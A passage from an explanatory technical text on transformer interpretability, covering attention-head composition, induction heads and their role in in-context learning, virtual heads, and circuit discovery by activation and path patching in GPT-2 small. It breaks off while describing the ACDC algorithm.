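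In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) looked for the features that make a query match a key in Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B. They used prompts that list items such as fruits, animals and vehicles and then ask for one category. In the heads that attended most selectively to the right items, they compared how queries relate to the keys of matching and non-matching items. One direction was enough for each category. Swapping the keys' components along five such directions moved attention, for example from a fruit to an animal, much more than swapping them along five random directions did.

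The swap did not move all the attention, so these heads also use information that the five directions don't capture. Lee and colleagues found a similar result with prompts that assign objects to boxes and ask where one object is. Some heads match the object by its identity and by its place in the list, and swapping both kinds of information moved most of the attention. They had to choose these features in advance, so their method can confirm a guess about why a head attends somewhere but can't identify all the reasons.

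A head may also be the wrong unit for some functions. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) decomposes a small language model's weight matrices into simpler parts. For two related parts of the attention calculation, the parts of $W_V$ most likely to matter at the same time were not confined to particular heads, so the information may pass through several heads at once. If so, a separate OV table for each head would show only part of the function.

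## How two attention heads form an induction head

In a model with two attention layers, the second-layer heads read a residual stream that already contains the first-layer heads' output. Elhage and colleagues call this interaction composition. A two-layer model without it would be a one-layer model with extra heads, and could only learn more skip-trigrams. Composition lets a pair of heads continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, even if that sequence never occurred in training. The second-layer head in such a pair is an induction head.

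### Three kinds of composition

A head reads the stream through $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, so an earlier head can affect it in three ways:

- **Q-composition:** the earlier head's output at the current position changes the query there, and so changes what the later head attends to.
- **K-composition:** the earlier head's output at another position changes the key there, and so changes which tokens attend to that position.
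- **V-composition:** the earlier head's output changes the value at a position, and so changes what the later head moves from it.

Only the first two change where the later head looks, because attention scores depend on queries and keys but not on values. Suppose $x_i$ is the embedding at position $i$ and $u_i$ is what one first-layer head has added there. The score that a second-layer head at position $i$ gives to position $j$ is then

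$$(x_i + u_i)^T W_{QK} (x_j + u_j) = x_i^T W_{QK} x_j + u_i^T W_{QK} x_j + x_i^T W_{QK} u_j + u_i^T W_{QK} u_j.$$

The first term is the score a one-layer model would compute. The second comes from Q-composition, the third from K-composition, and the fourth from both together. With 12 heads in the first layer, each side of the product has 13 parts, so the score expands into 169 terms. These are separate from the 169 paths in the expansion of the logits, which treats attention patterns as fixed.

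### Measuring composition from the weights

To find out which heads compose, Elhage and colleagues compared the directions one head writes to with the directions another reads from. For K-composition between a first-layer head $h_1$ and a second-layer head $h_2$, the composition score is

$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2} W_{OV}^{h_1} \rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2} \rVert_F \, \lVert W_{OV}^{h_1} \rVert_F}.$$

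The Frobenius norm $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score for Q-composition uses the transpose of $W_{QK}^{h_2}$, and that for V-composition uses $W_{OV}^{h_2}$.

For example, take a stream with two dimensions and the matrices

$$W_{QK}^{h_2} = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad W_{OV}^{h_1} = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}.$$

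The later head multiplies the first coordinate at the current position by the second coordinate at the position it might attend to. The earlier head writes only to the first coordinate, so it can change the later head's queries but not its keys. Accordingly, the product for K-composition is zero and the score for Q-composition is 1.

Two unrelated heads overlap a little by chance. For randomly oriented matrices in a stream with 768 dimensions, the score is about $1/\sqrt{768}$, or 0.036. Elhage and colleagues therefore subtracted the average score of random matrices of the same shapes as a baseline. Most pairs of heads in their two-layer model scored well below this baseline.

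In the original results, the only significant composition was K-composition involving a single first-layer head. That head attended mainly to the previous token, and less strongly to the current token and the one two places back. Several second-layer heads, the induction heads, read its output through their keys. Most other heads seemed to work independently, much like the heads of a one-layer model.

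Elhage and colleagues later published a correction because a bug had affected the diagram behind this finding. To save computing time, their software reordered the matrices in each product. This is safe when calculating eigenvalues, but it can change the Frobenius norm. In the example above, swapping the two matrices changes the K-composition score from 0 to 1. The faulty calculation happened to respond strongly to induction heads and filter out other kinds of composition.

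The corrected diagram still shows strong K-composition with the previous-token head, but it shows more composition than the paper reported. Two of the induction heads also rely on a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens, so the claim that only one first-layer head matters is wrong for this model.

Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) point out in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* that a few directions with large weights can dominate the composition score. They repeated the K-composition measurement on another two-layer attention-only model that has two previous-token heads. The composition score was high for only one of the two pairs that these heads form with the strongest induction head. Their own measure, which compares the directions two heads use and ignores the size of the weights, was high for both pairs and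 low for all other pairs.

*Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) tracked K-composition scores during training. The scores between the heads that became previous-token heads and those that became induction heads rose as the induction heads formed.

### Completing "Dursley"

Elhage and colleagues illustrated induction heads with the first paragraph of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone*, which repeats the name "Dursley". The model splits the name into three tokens, " D", "urs" and "ley". Suppose a text begins "Mr Dursley and Mrs D", and the model has to predict what comes after the second " D".

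1. In the first layer, the previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and copies information about the token there. At "urs", it adds a vector that represents " D".
2. In the second layer, the induction head computes its query at the second " D" from that token. It computes its keys from what the previous-token head wrote, so the key at "urs" represents " D". The two match, and the head attends to "urs".
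3. The induction head's OV circuit copies the token it attends to, which raises the logit for "urs".

The table shows why only one position matches:

| Token | Key represents | Matches the query " D"? |
|---|---|---|
| "Mr" | start of text | no |
| " D" | "Mr" | no |
| "urs" | " D" | yes |
| "ley" | "urs" | no |
| " and" | "ley" | no |
| " Mrs" | " and" | no |
| " D" | " Mrs" | no |

If the match scores 6 and the other six positions score 0, softmax gives "urs" about 98.5% of the attention. With an OV entry of 5 from "urs" to itself, the head adds about 4.9 to the logit for "urs". Once "urs" is the current token, the same steps raise the logit for "ley". If the current token has not occurred before, the induction head attends to a special token at the start of the text and has almost no effect.

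In the expansion of the attention scores, this mechanism is the term $\text{Id} \otimes A^{h_1} \otimes W$, where

$$W = W_E^T W_{QK}^{h_2} W_{OV}^{h_1} W_E.$$

The identity means that the query comes from the current token. $A^{h_1}$ is the previous-token head's attention pattern, which moves each token's information forward one position before it reaches the key. $W$ has an entry for each pair of tokens, and the mechanism requires large entries on the diagonal, where both tokens are the same.

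In a one-layer model, the key at "urs" represents only "urs", so a copying head could complete "Dursley" only if its weights already linked " D" to "urs". An induction head needs only a general rule for matching identical tokens, so it can complete a name that first appears in the current text.

The shift has to happen in the keys or queries. With V-composition, the second " D" could attend to the first and copy what an earlier head wrote there, but heads can't attend to later tokens, so nothing at the first " D" can contain information about the "urs" that follows it. *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling* (2024) discusses this limit and proposes changing the attention calculation so that a single layer can do what induction heads do.

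*Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) describes another route, which uses Q-composition. A first-layer head at the second " D" attends to the first " D" and copies its position. The second-layer head uses this position in its query to find the token one place further on. This requires the residual stream to contain position information. Elhage and colleagues' models add that information only when they compute queries and keys, so a head can't copy it from one token to another, and these models can't form induction heads this way.

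### Testing the explanation

Natural text is a weak test, since a head could attend to "urs" after " D" just because the two often occur together. So Elhage and colleagues gave the model a sequence of random tokens, repeated three times. In the second and third copies, the induction heads attended to the token that had followed the current token's earlier occurrence. Statistics about English can't explain this behavior. The result is strong evidence for what the heads do, but it is a diagram for one sequence and doesn't show which weights are responsible.

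The researchers tested this explanation with the eigenvalue test for copying. The table $W$ above, used for matching, and the head's OV table, used for copying, should both give higher values to pairs of identical tokens, so both should have mostly positive eigenvalues. When the researchers plotted every head by how positive its two sets of eigenvalues were, all the induction heads fell in the extreme corner where both are positive.

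These heads were first noticed because of their strong K-composition, and $W$ is a K-composition term, so this evidence might seem circular. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* replies that a large term need not be positive. This is correct, because reversing the sign of every entry in $W_{QK}^{h_2}$ would leave the composition score unchanged but turn all the positive eigenvalues of $W$ negative, so the head would avoid attending to matching tokens. Strong K-composition also implies nothing about the OV table.

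Neither test shows how much of an induction head's behaviour the mechanism explains. *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* describes an attempt to measure this in another two-layer attention-only model, with eight heads per layer. The researchers used text ending in tokens after which induction is often useful. When they replaced the induction heads' outputs with outputs from unrelated text, the model's loss rose from 0.160 to 0.213. They then restored only the information that the heads use according to the explanation, and measured how much of the increase disappeared.

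| Restored input to the induction heads | Simple explanation | Refined explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 51% | 97% |
| Keys | 79% | 94% |
| Values | 90% | 97% |
| All three at once | 35% | 89% |

Each of the first three rows restricts one kind of input and leaves the other two intact. The simple explanation above, in which queries and values come from the token embeddings and keys come from the previous-token head, recovered only 35% of the loss.

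In the refined version, most first-layer heads attend partly to the current token, which predictably changes how the residual stream represents it. The induction heads seem to rely on this change. Their queries and keys also use the last three tokens instead of one. In "Mrs Durs", for example, both " D" and "urs" match the earlier name, which is better evidence for "ley" than "urs" alone. This fits the corrected diagram, in which some induction heads read from a head that attends to several recent tokens.

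The previous-token head also has exceptions. In "I've", it often skips the apostrophe and attends from "ve" to "I". Accounting for some of these exceptions raised the total from 86% to 89%. The basic mechanism is therefore real, but it doesn't fully explain the behavior, even in a model with 16 heads and no MLP layers.

### Virtual attention heads

V-composition creates what Elhage and colleagues call a virtual attention head. If a head $g$ moves information from one position to another, and a later head $h$ moves it on to a third, their combined effect has the same form as that of a single head:

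$$(A^{h} \otimes W_{OV}^{h})(A^{g} \otimes W_{OV}^{g}) = (A^{h} A^{g}) \otimes (W_{OV}^{h} W_{OV}^{g}).$$

The first bracket on the right is the virtual head's attention pattern, and the second is its OV matrix.

Suppose two previous-token heads give the previous token 80% and 90% of their attention. The virtual head they form gives at least 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of its attention to the token two places back. A head that attends to the subject of a clause could similarly combine with one that attends to the previous clause. Q- and K-composition can't be reduced to a single head in this way, because they change an attention pattern before the softmax.

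The composition scores suggested that no individual virtual head was important in the two-layer model. But with 12 heads per layer, there are 144 virtual heads, and many small effects could add up. Virtual heads also can't be switched off directly, because they exist only as terms in the expanded equation. Calculating every term separately would be very slow, and exponentially slower in deeper models.

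Elhage and colleagues found a way to remove them by running the model several times on the same text. The first run records the attention patterns, and all later runs use those patterns. In each later run, the researchers save what every head outputs, but add something else to the stream in its place:

| Run | Added to the stream in place of each head's output | Paths that reach the logits |
|---|---|---|
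| 2 | nothing | direct path only |
| 3 | the output saved in run 2 | direct path and single heads |
| 4 | the output saved in run 3 | all paths, including virtual heads |

In run 2, the first layer adds nothing to the residual stream, so the second-layer heads receive only the token embeddings and their saved outputs contain no contribution from first-layer heads. Run 3 adds the outputs saved in run 2 to the stream, so it includes every path through one head but none through two. The second-layer heads now receive the first layer's output, and their new outputs are saved and added in run 4. The difference in loss between runs 3 and 4 is the marginal effect of all the virtual heads together. In a deeper model, each further run would add paths that are one head longer.

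The effect was small, so Elhage and colleagues concluded that the direct path and the individual heads, especially those in the second layer, deserved more study than the virtual heads. This result is not evidence against K-composition, because the recorded attention patterns already include its effects and the induction heads therefore attend to the right tokens in every run.

"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" still describes virtual heads as likely to matter more in larger models, partly because there are so many of them. A model with 12 layers of 12 heads has 144 ordinary heads, but 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers and 380,160 chains of three. Ordinary heads are also larger than some tasks require. Each has one attention pattern and often 64 dimensions for moving information, which is more than a model needs to carry forward a simple fact such as whether a text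 is in the past tense. Virtual heads could do many such tasks without a dedicated head for each.

Later work gives this expectation some support. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to". Earlier research had found that a head in layer 3 detects the repeated name and a head in layer 7 uses this information in its values, which is V-composition. The layer 7 head then affects the queries of a layer 9 head, which copies the other name.

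Heads known to interact did not reliably have higher ordinary composition scores than random heads. Merullo and colleagues therefore split each head's matrix into 64 components, each of which reads from one direction and writes to one direction. Two components of the layer 3 head composed with the layer 7 heads far more strongly than the rest. Adding or removing the signal in these two directions changed which name the layer 9 head avoided. V-composition therefore affects behaviour in at least one circuit of a larger model, through a signal that occupies too few directions to show up reliably in the ordinary score.

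It's less clear how common such circuits are. Yamagiwa and colleagues listed the 20 strongest connections from outputs to values in GPT-2 small, and only one joined two heads with known roles in this task. A model trained only on the task can also learn a different solution. In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari (2025) used a version with six-token sequences and found that a two-layer model with one head per layer composed mainly through queries and keys. A one-layer model with two heads also solved this version perfectly, so the task didn't require composition.

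In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained a single sparse autoencoder on the values of the heads in both layer 4 and layer 10 of an 18-layer model, and compared it with separate autoencoders for each layer. The joint autoencoder needed about half as many active features for the same accuracy. This suggests that the two layers handle some of the same information, but it doesn't necessarily mean that one layer's heads feed the other's.

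Chains of attention heads are hard to measure partly because there are so many of them. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) note that the number of paths through attention heads between two features grows exponentially with the number of layers separating them. Their method avoids this by describing the residual stream in terms of learned features at every layer, so each step passes through at most one attention layer. A virtual head then appears as two separate steps with features in between, so the method doesn't measure its effect as a unit.

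## Induction heads in larger models

Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in two-layer attention-only models, which are much simpler than the models people use. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, looked for them in models with up to 13 billion parameters. They made two claims, which need separate evidence. The first is that induction heads exist in transformers of all sizes and copy patterns from earlier in the text. The second, a hypothesis, is that these heads account for most in-context learning, a model's ability to use information in its input without changing its weights.

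### Identifying the heads by their behaviour

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 models. The small ones had one to six layers, with or without MLP layers. The full-scale models ranged from 13 million parameters in 4 layers to 13 billion parameters in 40 layers.

The researchers couldn't reverse engineer induction heads in models with MLP layers, so they defined an induction head by what it does when a random sequence of tokens repeats. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence (prefix matching) and raise that token's logit (copying). For a sequence of $N$ tokens, the prefix-matching score is the average attention from each position $i$ in the second copy to position $i - N + 1$. If $N$ is 50, position 60 repeats position 10, so the score includes the attention from position 60 to position 11.

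With this definition, we can test whether the behaviour found in small models also occurs in large ones, but not whether the same mechanism produces it. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence that some induction heads in GPT-2 use a different mechanism, in which an earlier head copies the position of a matching token.

Induction heads formed in all the models with more than one layer, and later studies found them in many other models. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports that the best head in each of eight small open models scored between 0.869 and 0.978 for prefix matching, compared with about 0.011 for a random head. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) examined SpiritLM, which processes both speech and text. Of the 50 best prefix-matching heads for speech, 25 were also among the 50 best for text, and removing either group of 50 substantially lowered in-context learning.

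### A sudden change early in training

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning as the loss at the 500th token of a text minus the loss at the 50th, averaged over many texts. The loss at a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, expressed in nats. If the average loss is 3.0 at the 50th token and 2.6 at the 500th, the score is −0.4, which means the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th token as at the 50th.

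The size of this difference was below 0.15 nats early in training. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training text, it rose to about 0.4, and it stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the loss curve has a bump there. Olsson and colleagues called this a phase change. One-layer models, which can't form ordinary induction heads, had no bump and never developed much in-context learning.

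The models' predictions changed as induction heads would change them. In the opening of *Harry Potter*, the models became much better at completing later mentions of "The Dursleys" but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because they now predicted "Dursley" after "Mrs".

But a shared cause could also explain the timing. Olsson and colleagues suggest that models may learn at this point to combine layers in general, which could produce induction heads and other useful circuits at the same time. The timing evidence is also weaker for the large models, which had only 14 or 15 saved snapshots each, compared with 200 for each small model.

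To test the connection, the researchers changed the architecture so that a head could form its keys from two neighbouring tokens:

$$k_j' = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1 - \sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

Training sets $\alpha$ separately for each head, and $\sigma$ turns it into a number between 0 and 1. When $\sigma(\alpha)$ is close to 0, the key at "urs" in "Dursley" represents the preceding " D", so the head doesn't need a previous-token head in an earlier layer. With these "smeared keys", one-layer models developed in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier than they did without them. This is better evidence than the timing alone, because the researchers made induction easier and in-context learning changed too. However, they tried smeared keys only in models with one or two layers.

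### Which evidence is causal

The strongest evidence comes from removing heads after training. Olsson and colleagues made more than 50,000 such ablations in total across their models. In small attention-only models, nearly all in-context learning came from induction heads. Removing most other heads increased the in-context learning score, apparently because context helps a model more when it is worse at ordinary prediction.

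The results are harder to interpret in models with MLP layers, because in-context learning may depend on interactions between attention and MLP layers. *Reading Without a Reader* supports this caution. In a 70-million-parameter Pythia model, removing the best induction head lowered a score for completing copied sequences by 1.41, but removing the MLP layer at the same depth lowered it by 2.16.

Olsson and colleagues described three heads in the 13-billion-parameter model that fit the definition of an induction head, but they did no ablations on the full-scale models. One head copied text literally, and another attended to the matching words when the same sentence appeared in English, French and German. The third worked on lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depends on whether the line contains a month or a colour, and whether it contains an animal or a fruit.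 It gave about 65% of its attention to earlier lines of the correct type. The examples show that the same head can copy random tokens and match more abstract patterns, but three chosen heads aren't enough to determine how much of the model's in-context learning works this way.

The researchers rated each line of evidence for the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning:

| Evidence | Small attention-only models | Small models with MLP layers | Large models |
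|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and in-context learning appear together | medium, correlational | medium, correlational | medium, correlational |
| Smeared keys shift both | medium, interventional | medium, interventional | weak, interventional |
| Removing heads lowers in-context learning | strong, causal | medium, causal | not tested |
| Some heads match abstract patterns | – | – | plausibility only |
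| The known mechanism should help | weak, mechanistic | – | – |
| Large models resemble small ones | – | – | analogy only |

The ratings are higher for the weaker claim that induction heads contribute something. The ablations are strong causal evidence for it in both kinds of small model, and the known mechanism is medium evidence for it in large models.

### What induction heads need in order to form

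Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, studied why the change is so sudden. They trained two-layer attention-only models on sequences of images. Each sequence had two labelled images, followed by an image from one of the same two classes that the model had to label. The labels changed from sequence to sequence, so the model couldn't memorize them. Accuracy stayed at about 50% for a while, because the model was guessing between the two labels it had seen, and then rose to almost 100% as induction heads formed.

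Singh and colleagues used a method they call clamping, which holds some parts of the circuit fixed during training as if the model had already learned them. They concluded that three parts have to develop together: the previous-token head, the induction head's matching of queries to keys, and its copying of the label to the output.

The model learned smoothly when the researchers clamped everything except the copying, and fairly smoothly when they clamped everything except the matching. A simplified calculation shows why learning all three parts together looks sudden. Suppose the circuit's effect is the product of the strengths of its parts, and each is at 10%. The effect is then 0.1%, and doubling one part raises it only to 0.2%, so training does little to strengthen any of them. If the other two parts are already at 100%, the same change raises the effect from 10% to 20%.

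Singh and colleagues also found that induction heads can replace one another. Removing the strongest of the eight second-layer heads left accuracy at about 98%, and so did removing the other seven. Removing heads one at a time can therefore make each head seem unimportant even when the group is essential. Olsson and colleagues had warned that, for this reason, their own ablations might understate what induction heads do.

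Training settings affect when the heads form. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, fitted a formula for the number of training tokens $N$ at which induction heads appear:

$$N = T\,B^{0.63}\,C^{0.38}$$

$B$ is the number of text sequences in each training step, $C$ is the length of each sequence in tokens, and $T$ is about 570,000. With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 46 million tokens. Its predictions correlated at 0.986 with the observed values in models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and model size had no significant effect.

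Induction heads also form only if copying helps predict the training text. Aoyama and colleagues generated texts in which they controlled how often a token reappeared and how often the same token followed it again. When reappearances made up 10% of the text, induction heads formed if the same token followed at least 30% of the time. If it followed only 10% of the time, they never formed, even when reappearances made up 90% of the text. In models trained on ordinary text, induction heads failed to form only when sequences were 16 tokens or shorter. These results help explain why induction heads are so common, but not how much a large model relies on them.

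### Copying words instead of tokens

An induction head copies one token at a time, which suits tasks like translation poorly because a word and its translation may have different numbers of tokens. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found heads that copy whole words in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They call these concept induction heads, and call the familiar kind token induction heads.

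To find them, the researchers used repeated sequences ending in a word such as "waxwing", which the tokenizer splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". They took each head's output just before the second "w" and inserted it at the same place in a prompt whose first half was unrelated. If this made "ax" more likely after "w", the head had probably carried information about the whole word. These heads usually attend to the last token of the next word, while token induction heads attend to its first token.

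Feucht and colleagues then removed each kind of head and asked the models to copy or translate lists of ten words. Without token induction heads, Llama-2-7B failed to copy nonsense but could still translate. Removing concept induction heads made it worse at translating and at producing synonyms and antonyms, but not at literal copying. It could still copy English words after either removal, since it could use the remaining kind of head. Two other models behaved similarly, but the effect of removing token induction heads was less clear in Pythia-6.9B.

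With 32 token induction heads removed, Llama-2-7B paraphrased sentences it was supposed to copy. Llama-3-8B rewrote a Python loop in a shorter form that was meant to do the same thing.

These results partly support Olsson and colleagues' idea that models copy meanings as well as tokens. But the strongest concept heads and the strongest token heads were mostly different, so the heads that copy random tokens may not be responsible for more abstract copying.

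### Function vectors and few-shot learning

"In-context learning" often means few-shot learning, in which a prompt contains a few solved examples of a task and the model has to solve a new one. Olsson and colleagues measured the fall in loss instead because it doesn't depend on a choice of tasks. But their score was nearly the same for a two-layer model and a 13-billion-parameter one. The larger model predicted better throughout, but it gained most of its advantage in the first ten tokens, which the score doesn't cover. The score can therefore miss much of what larger models do better.

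Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two measures in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They studied induction heads and function-vector heads, whose outputs carry a compact representation of the task. To identify function-vector heads, they shuffled the answers in prompts with ten solved examples, so the examples no longer showed the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on unshuffled prompts. The more this raised the probability of the correct answer, the higher the head's function-vector score.

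Feucht and colleagues distinguish attention heads that carry a word from those that carry a task. When they moved the outputs of concept induction heads from a Spanish–Italian translation prompt to a Japanese–Chinese one, the model produced the first prompt's word in Chinese. When they moved the outputs of function-vector heads between translation prompts, the model kept the word but changed the output language.

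Yin and Steinhardt replaced the outputs of the top 1% to 20% of heads of each type (induction and function-vector) with average values and tested the models on 19 few-shot tasks. Removing function-vector heads lowered accuracy more than removing induction heads did, especially in larger models. Removing induction heads also did more damage than removing random heads, but many heads score fairly highly for both types of behaviour. When the researchers kept the top 2% of function-vector heads, removing induction heads from models with more than a billion parameters did about as little damage as removing random heads.

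The result was different for the fall in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected this measure more than removing function-vector heads did, although the gap narrowed as models grew. The study therefore contradicts Olsson and colleagues, who had explicitly used this measure, less directly than it contradicts the common view that induction heads drive few-shot learning. Yin and Steinhardt describe the earlier work as a study of models with one to three layers. It actually included models with up to 40 layers, but its causal evidence came only from small ones.

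The most recent test had a similar result. Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, compared an ordinary 3-billion-parameter model with a "grown" model, built by repeatedly duplicating layers during training, and a "looped" model, which applies one block of layers twice. In all three, removing function-vector heads hurt few-shot learning more than removing induction heads did, while the reverse was true for the loss-based score.

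Kapl and colleagues also measured the damage from ablation at each position in the text, and their results show a problem with the loss-based score. After the first few tokens, the increase in loss from removing function-vector heads soon levelled off, while the increase from removing induction heads kept growing. An ablation that raises the loss by 0.5 nats at both the 50th and the 500th token leaves the score unchanged, while one that raises it by 0.1 and 0.4 nats worsens the score by 0.3, even though the first ablation does more harm at both positions. In the ordinary model, function-vector heads remained more important than induction heads even late in the text. In the grown and looped models, induction heads eventually became more important, so their role also depends on how the model is built.

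The second claim therefore holds for small attention-only models on the measure that Olsson and colleagues chose. The evidence from few-shot learning in larger models is against it. Induction heads clearly contribute to the fall in loss in larger models, but they could matter more than function-vector heads without accounting for most of that fall.

Induction heads may still matter for few-shot learning because of their role earlier in training. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Yin and Steinhardt found that many function-vector heads had first behaved like induction heads, but saw no head change in the other direction. They suggest that induction may be a simpler mechanism that helps a model learn the function-vector mechanism. To test this, they propose removing induction heads during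 training and checking whether function-vector heads still form.

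## Finding and testing circuits by intervention

Olsson and colleagues tested induction heads by removing them. Other researchers applied the same approach to whole circuits, and the meaning of "circuit" shifted. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) uses the word for the part of a model responsible for one behaviour, and the nodes of such a circuit are components such as attention heads instead of features. Researchers now test a proposed circuit by replacing the outputs of everything outside it and checking whether the model still shows the behaviour. A circuit can pass this test before anyone knows what its components compute.

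### Patching one prompt pair

Activation patching uses two prompts, called clean and corrupted, that differ in the information under study:

- **Clean:** "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to"
- **Corrupted:** "When Alice and Peter went to the store, Simon gave a drink to"

The clean prompt should continue with "Mary". A convenient measure is the logit difference, the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". In this invented example, it is 3.5 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted prompt, which contains neither name.

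To test a head A, a researcher runs the corrupted prompt and saves A's output. The researcher then runs the clean prompt, replaces A's output with the saved one, and runs the later layers as usual. If the logit difference falls from 3.5 to 2.0, A's information about the names contributed 1.5 to it on this prompt.

Patching also works in the other direction, by inserting A's clean output into the corrupted run. This tests whether restoring A is enough to bring the behaviour back, while the first version tests whether the behaviour depends on A. The two tests can give different results. If either of two heads is enough to produce the behaviour, corrupting one changes nothing, but restoring one brings the behaviour back. If both heads are necessary, corrupting either destroys the behaviour, and restoring only one does not bring it back.

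Activation patching doesn't show how A affects the output. A might raise the logit for "Mary" directly, or it might change what a later head B attends to. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to separate these routes. To measure A's effect on B's queries, they:

1. run the clean prompt with A's output taken from the corrupted run and every other head frozen at its clean output
2. save the queries that B would compute in this run
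3. run the clean prompt again with B using the saved queries, and let everything after B respond.

Freezing the other heads blocks every route from A to B that passes through a third head. MLP layers are not frozen, so routes through them still count as direct. In the invented example, if patching A's direct path to the logits lowered the logit difference by 0.1 and patching its path to B's queries lowered it by 1.3, then A would affect the logit difference mainly by changing where B attends.

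### The indirect object circuit

Wang and colleagues used path patching to explain how GPT-2 small completes sentences like the clean prompt above, a task they call indirect object identification. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each. Across 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, the model gave the correct name a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

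The proposed circuit has 26 attention heads, which together find the names, rule out the one that appears twice, and output the other.

| Class | Heads | What they do in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and record its position |
| Previous token | 2 | At "went", copy information about the "John" before it |
| Induction | 4 | At the second "John", attend to "went", which also reveals the position of the first "John" |
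| S-inhibition | 4 | At the last token, attend to the second "John" and steer the name movers away from that name |
| Name mover | 3 | At the last token, attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Attend to names and lower their logits |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Take over the copying when the name movers are missing |

The researchers worked backwards from the logits. They patched direct paths to the output and found three heads in layers 9 and 10, called name movers, that helped produce the correct answer. On average, these heads gave the correct name 59% of their attention. To check that they copy names in general, the researchers passed the residual stream at various names through each head's OV matrix and the unembedding. The name itself was among the five highest logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The researchers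 then patched paths into the name movers' queries and found the S-inhibition heads.

The S-inhibition heads pass on both which name is repeated and where it first appeared. Wang and colleagues separated the two by inserting the heads' outputs from altered sentences. Reversing the identity information lowered the average logit difference from 3.55 to 1.77, while reversing the position information lowered it to −0.99, meaning that the wrong name now had the higher logit on average. The circuit therefore works largely by passing along a word's location rather than the word itself.

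### Three tests of the explanation

Wang and colleagues ran the circuit alone by replacing the output of every head outside it with that head's average output over sentences that had the same template but three unrelated names. This method, called mean ablation, removes information about which name is repeated but keeps what all the sentences share, such as the fact that a name should come next. Setting the outputs to zero removes both kinds of information and gave noisy results.

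Faithfulness measures how closely the circuit reproduces the model's behaviour. The circuit's average logit difference was 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, so it achieved 87% of the model's performance.

The backup heads show why faithfulness isn't enough. When the researchers removed all three name movers from the model, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. They suspect the model learned this redundancy because it was trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network. If a model contains two complete copies of a mechanism, a circuit with one copy can be perfectly faithful and still omit half of what the model uses.

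Completeness tests for such omissions. If $F$ is the average logit difference, $M$ the model and $C$ the circuit, then

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small for every set $K$ of components in the circuit. In other words, the circuit and the model should suffer equally when they lose the same parts. The difference was small for random sets and for whole classes of heads. But when the researchers searched for sets that made it large, they found differences of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The circuit therefore failed its hardest test.

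Minimality requires every component to matter. For each head, the researchers found a situation in which removing it changed the logit difference by at least 1% of the model's total. This is a low threshold, and they acknowledge that some heads contribute little.

They also tried a smaller circuit without the backup and negative name movers. Its logit difference was only 0.1 away from the model's, so it was more faithful than the full circuit. But it was less complete, and did worse when they removed random sets or whole classes of heads.

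The explanation did lead to a successful prediction. If the model avoids repeated names, repeating the correct name should confuse it. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" made the model prefer the wrong name 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the added sentence repeated "John" instead. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit. They also left the MLP layers largely unexplained, although the model can't do the task without those after the first layer.

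### Automating the search

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, divide circuit research into three steps. Researchers first choose a behaviour, prompts that elicit it and a way to measure it. They then decide which parts of the model to treat as nodes in a graph. Finally, they patch repeatedly until they have removed everything the behaviour doesn't need. The paper's algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), automates only the last step. Researchers still have to work out what the remaining components do.

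At the level of heads and MLP layers, GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges, because each component can affect every later one through the residual stream. ACDC starts at the output and works back towards the input, testing one edge at a time. It replaces the edge's value with the value from the corrupted prompt, then measures the KL divergence (the difference between two probability distributions) between the resulting predictions and the full model's. If the divergence rises by less than a threshold $\tau$, ACDC removes the edge permanently.

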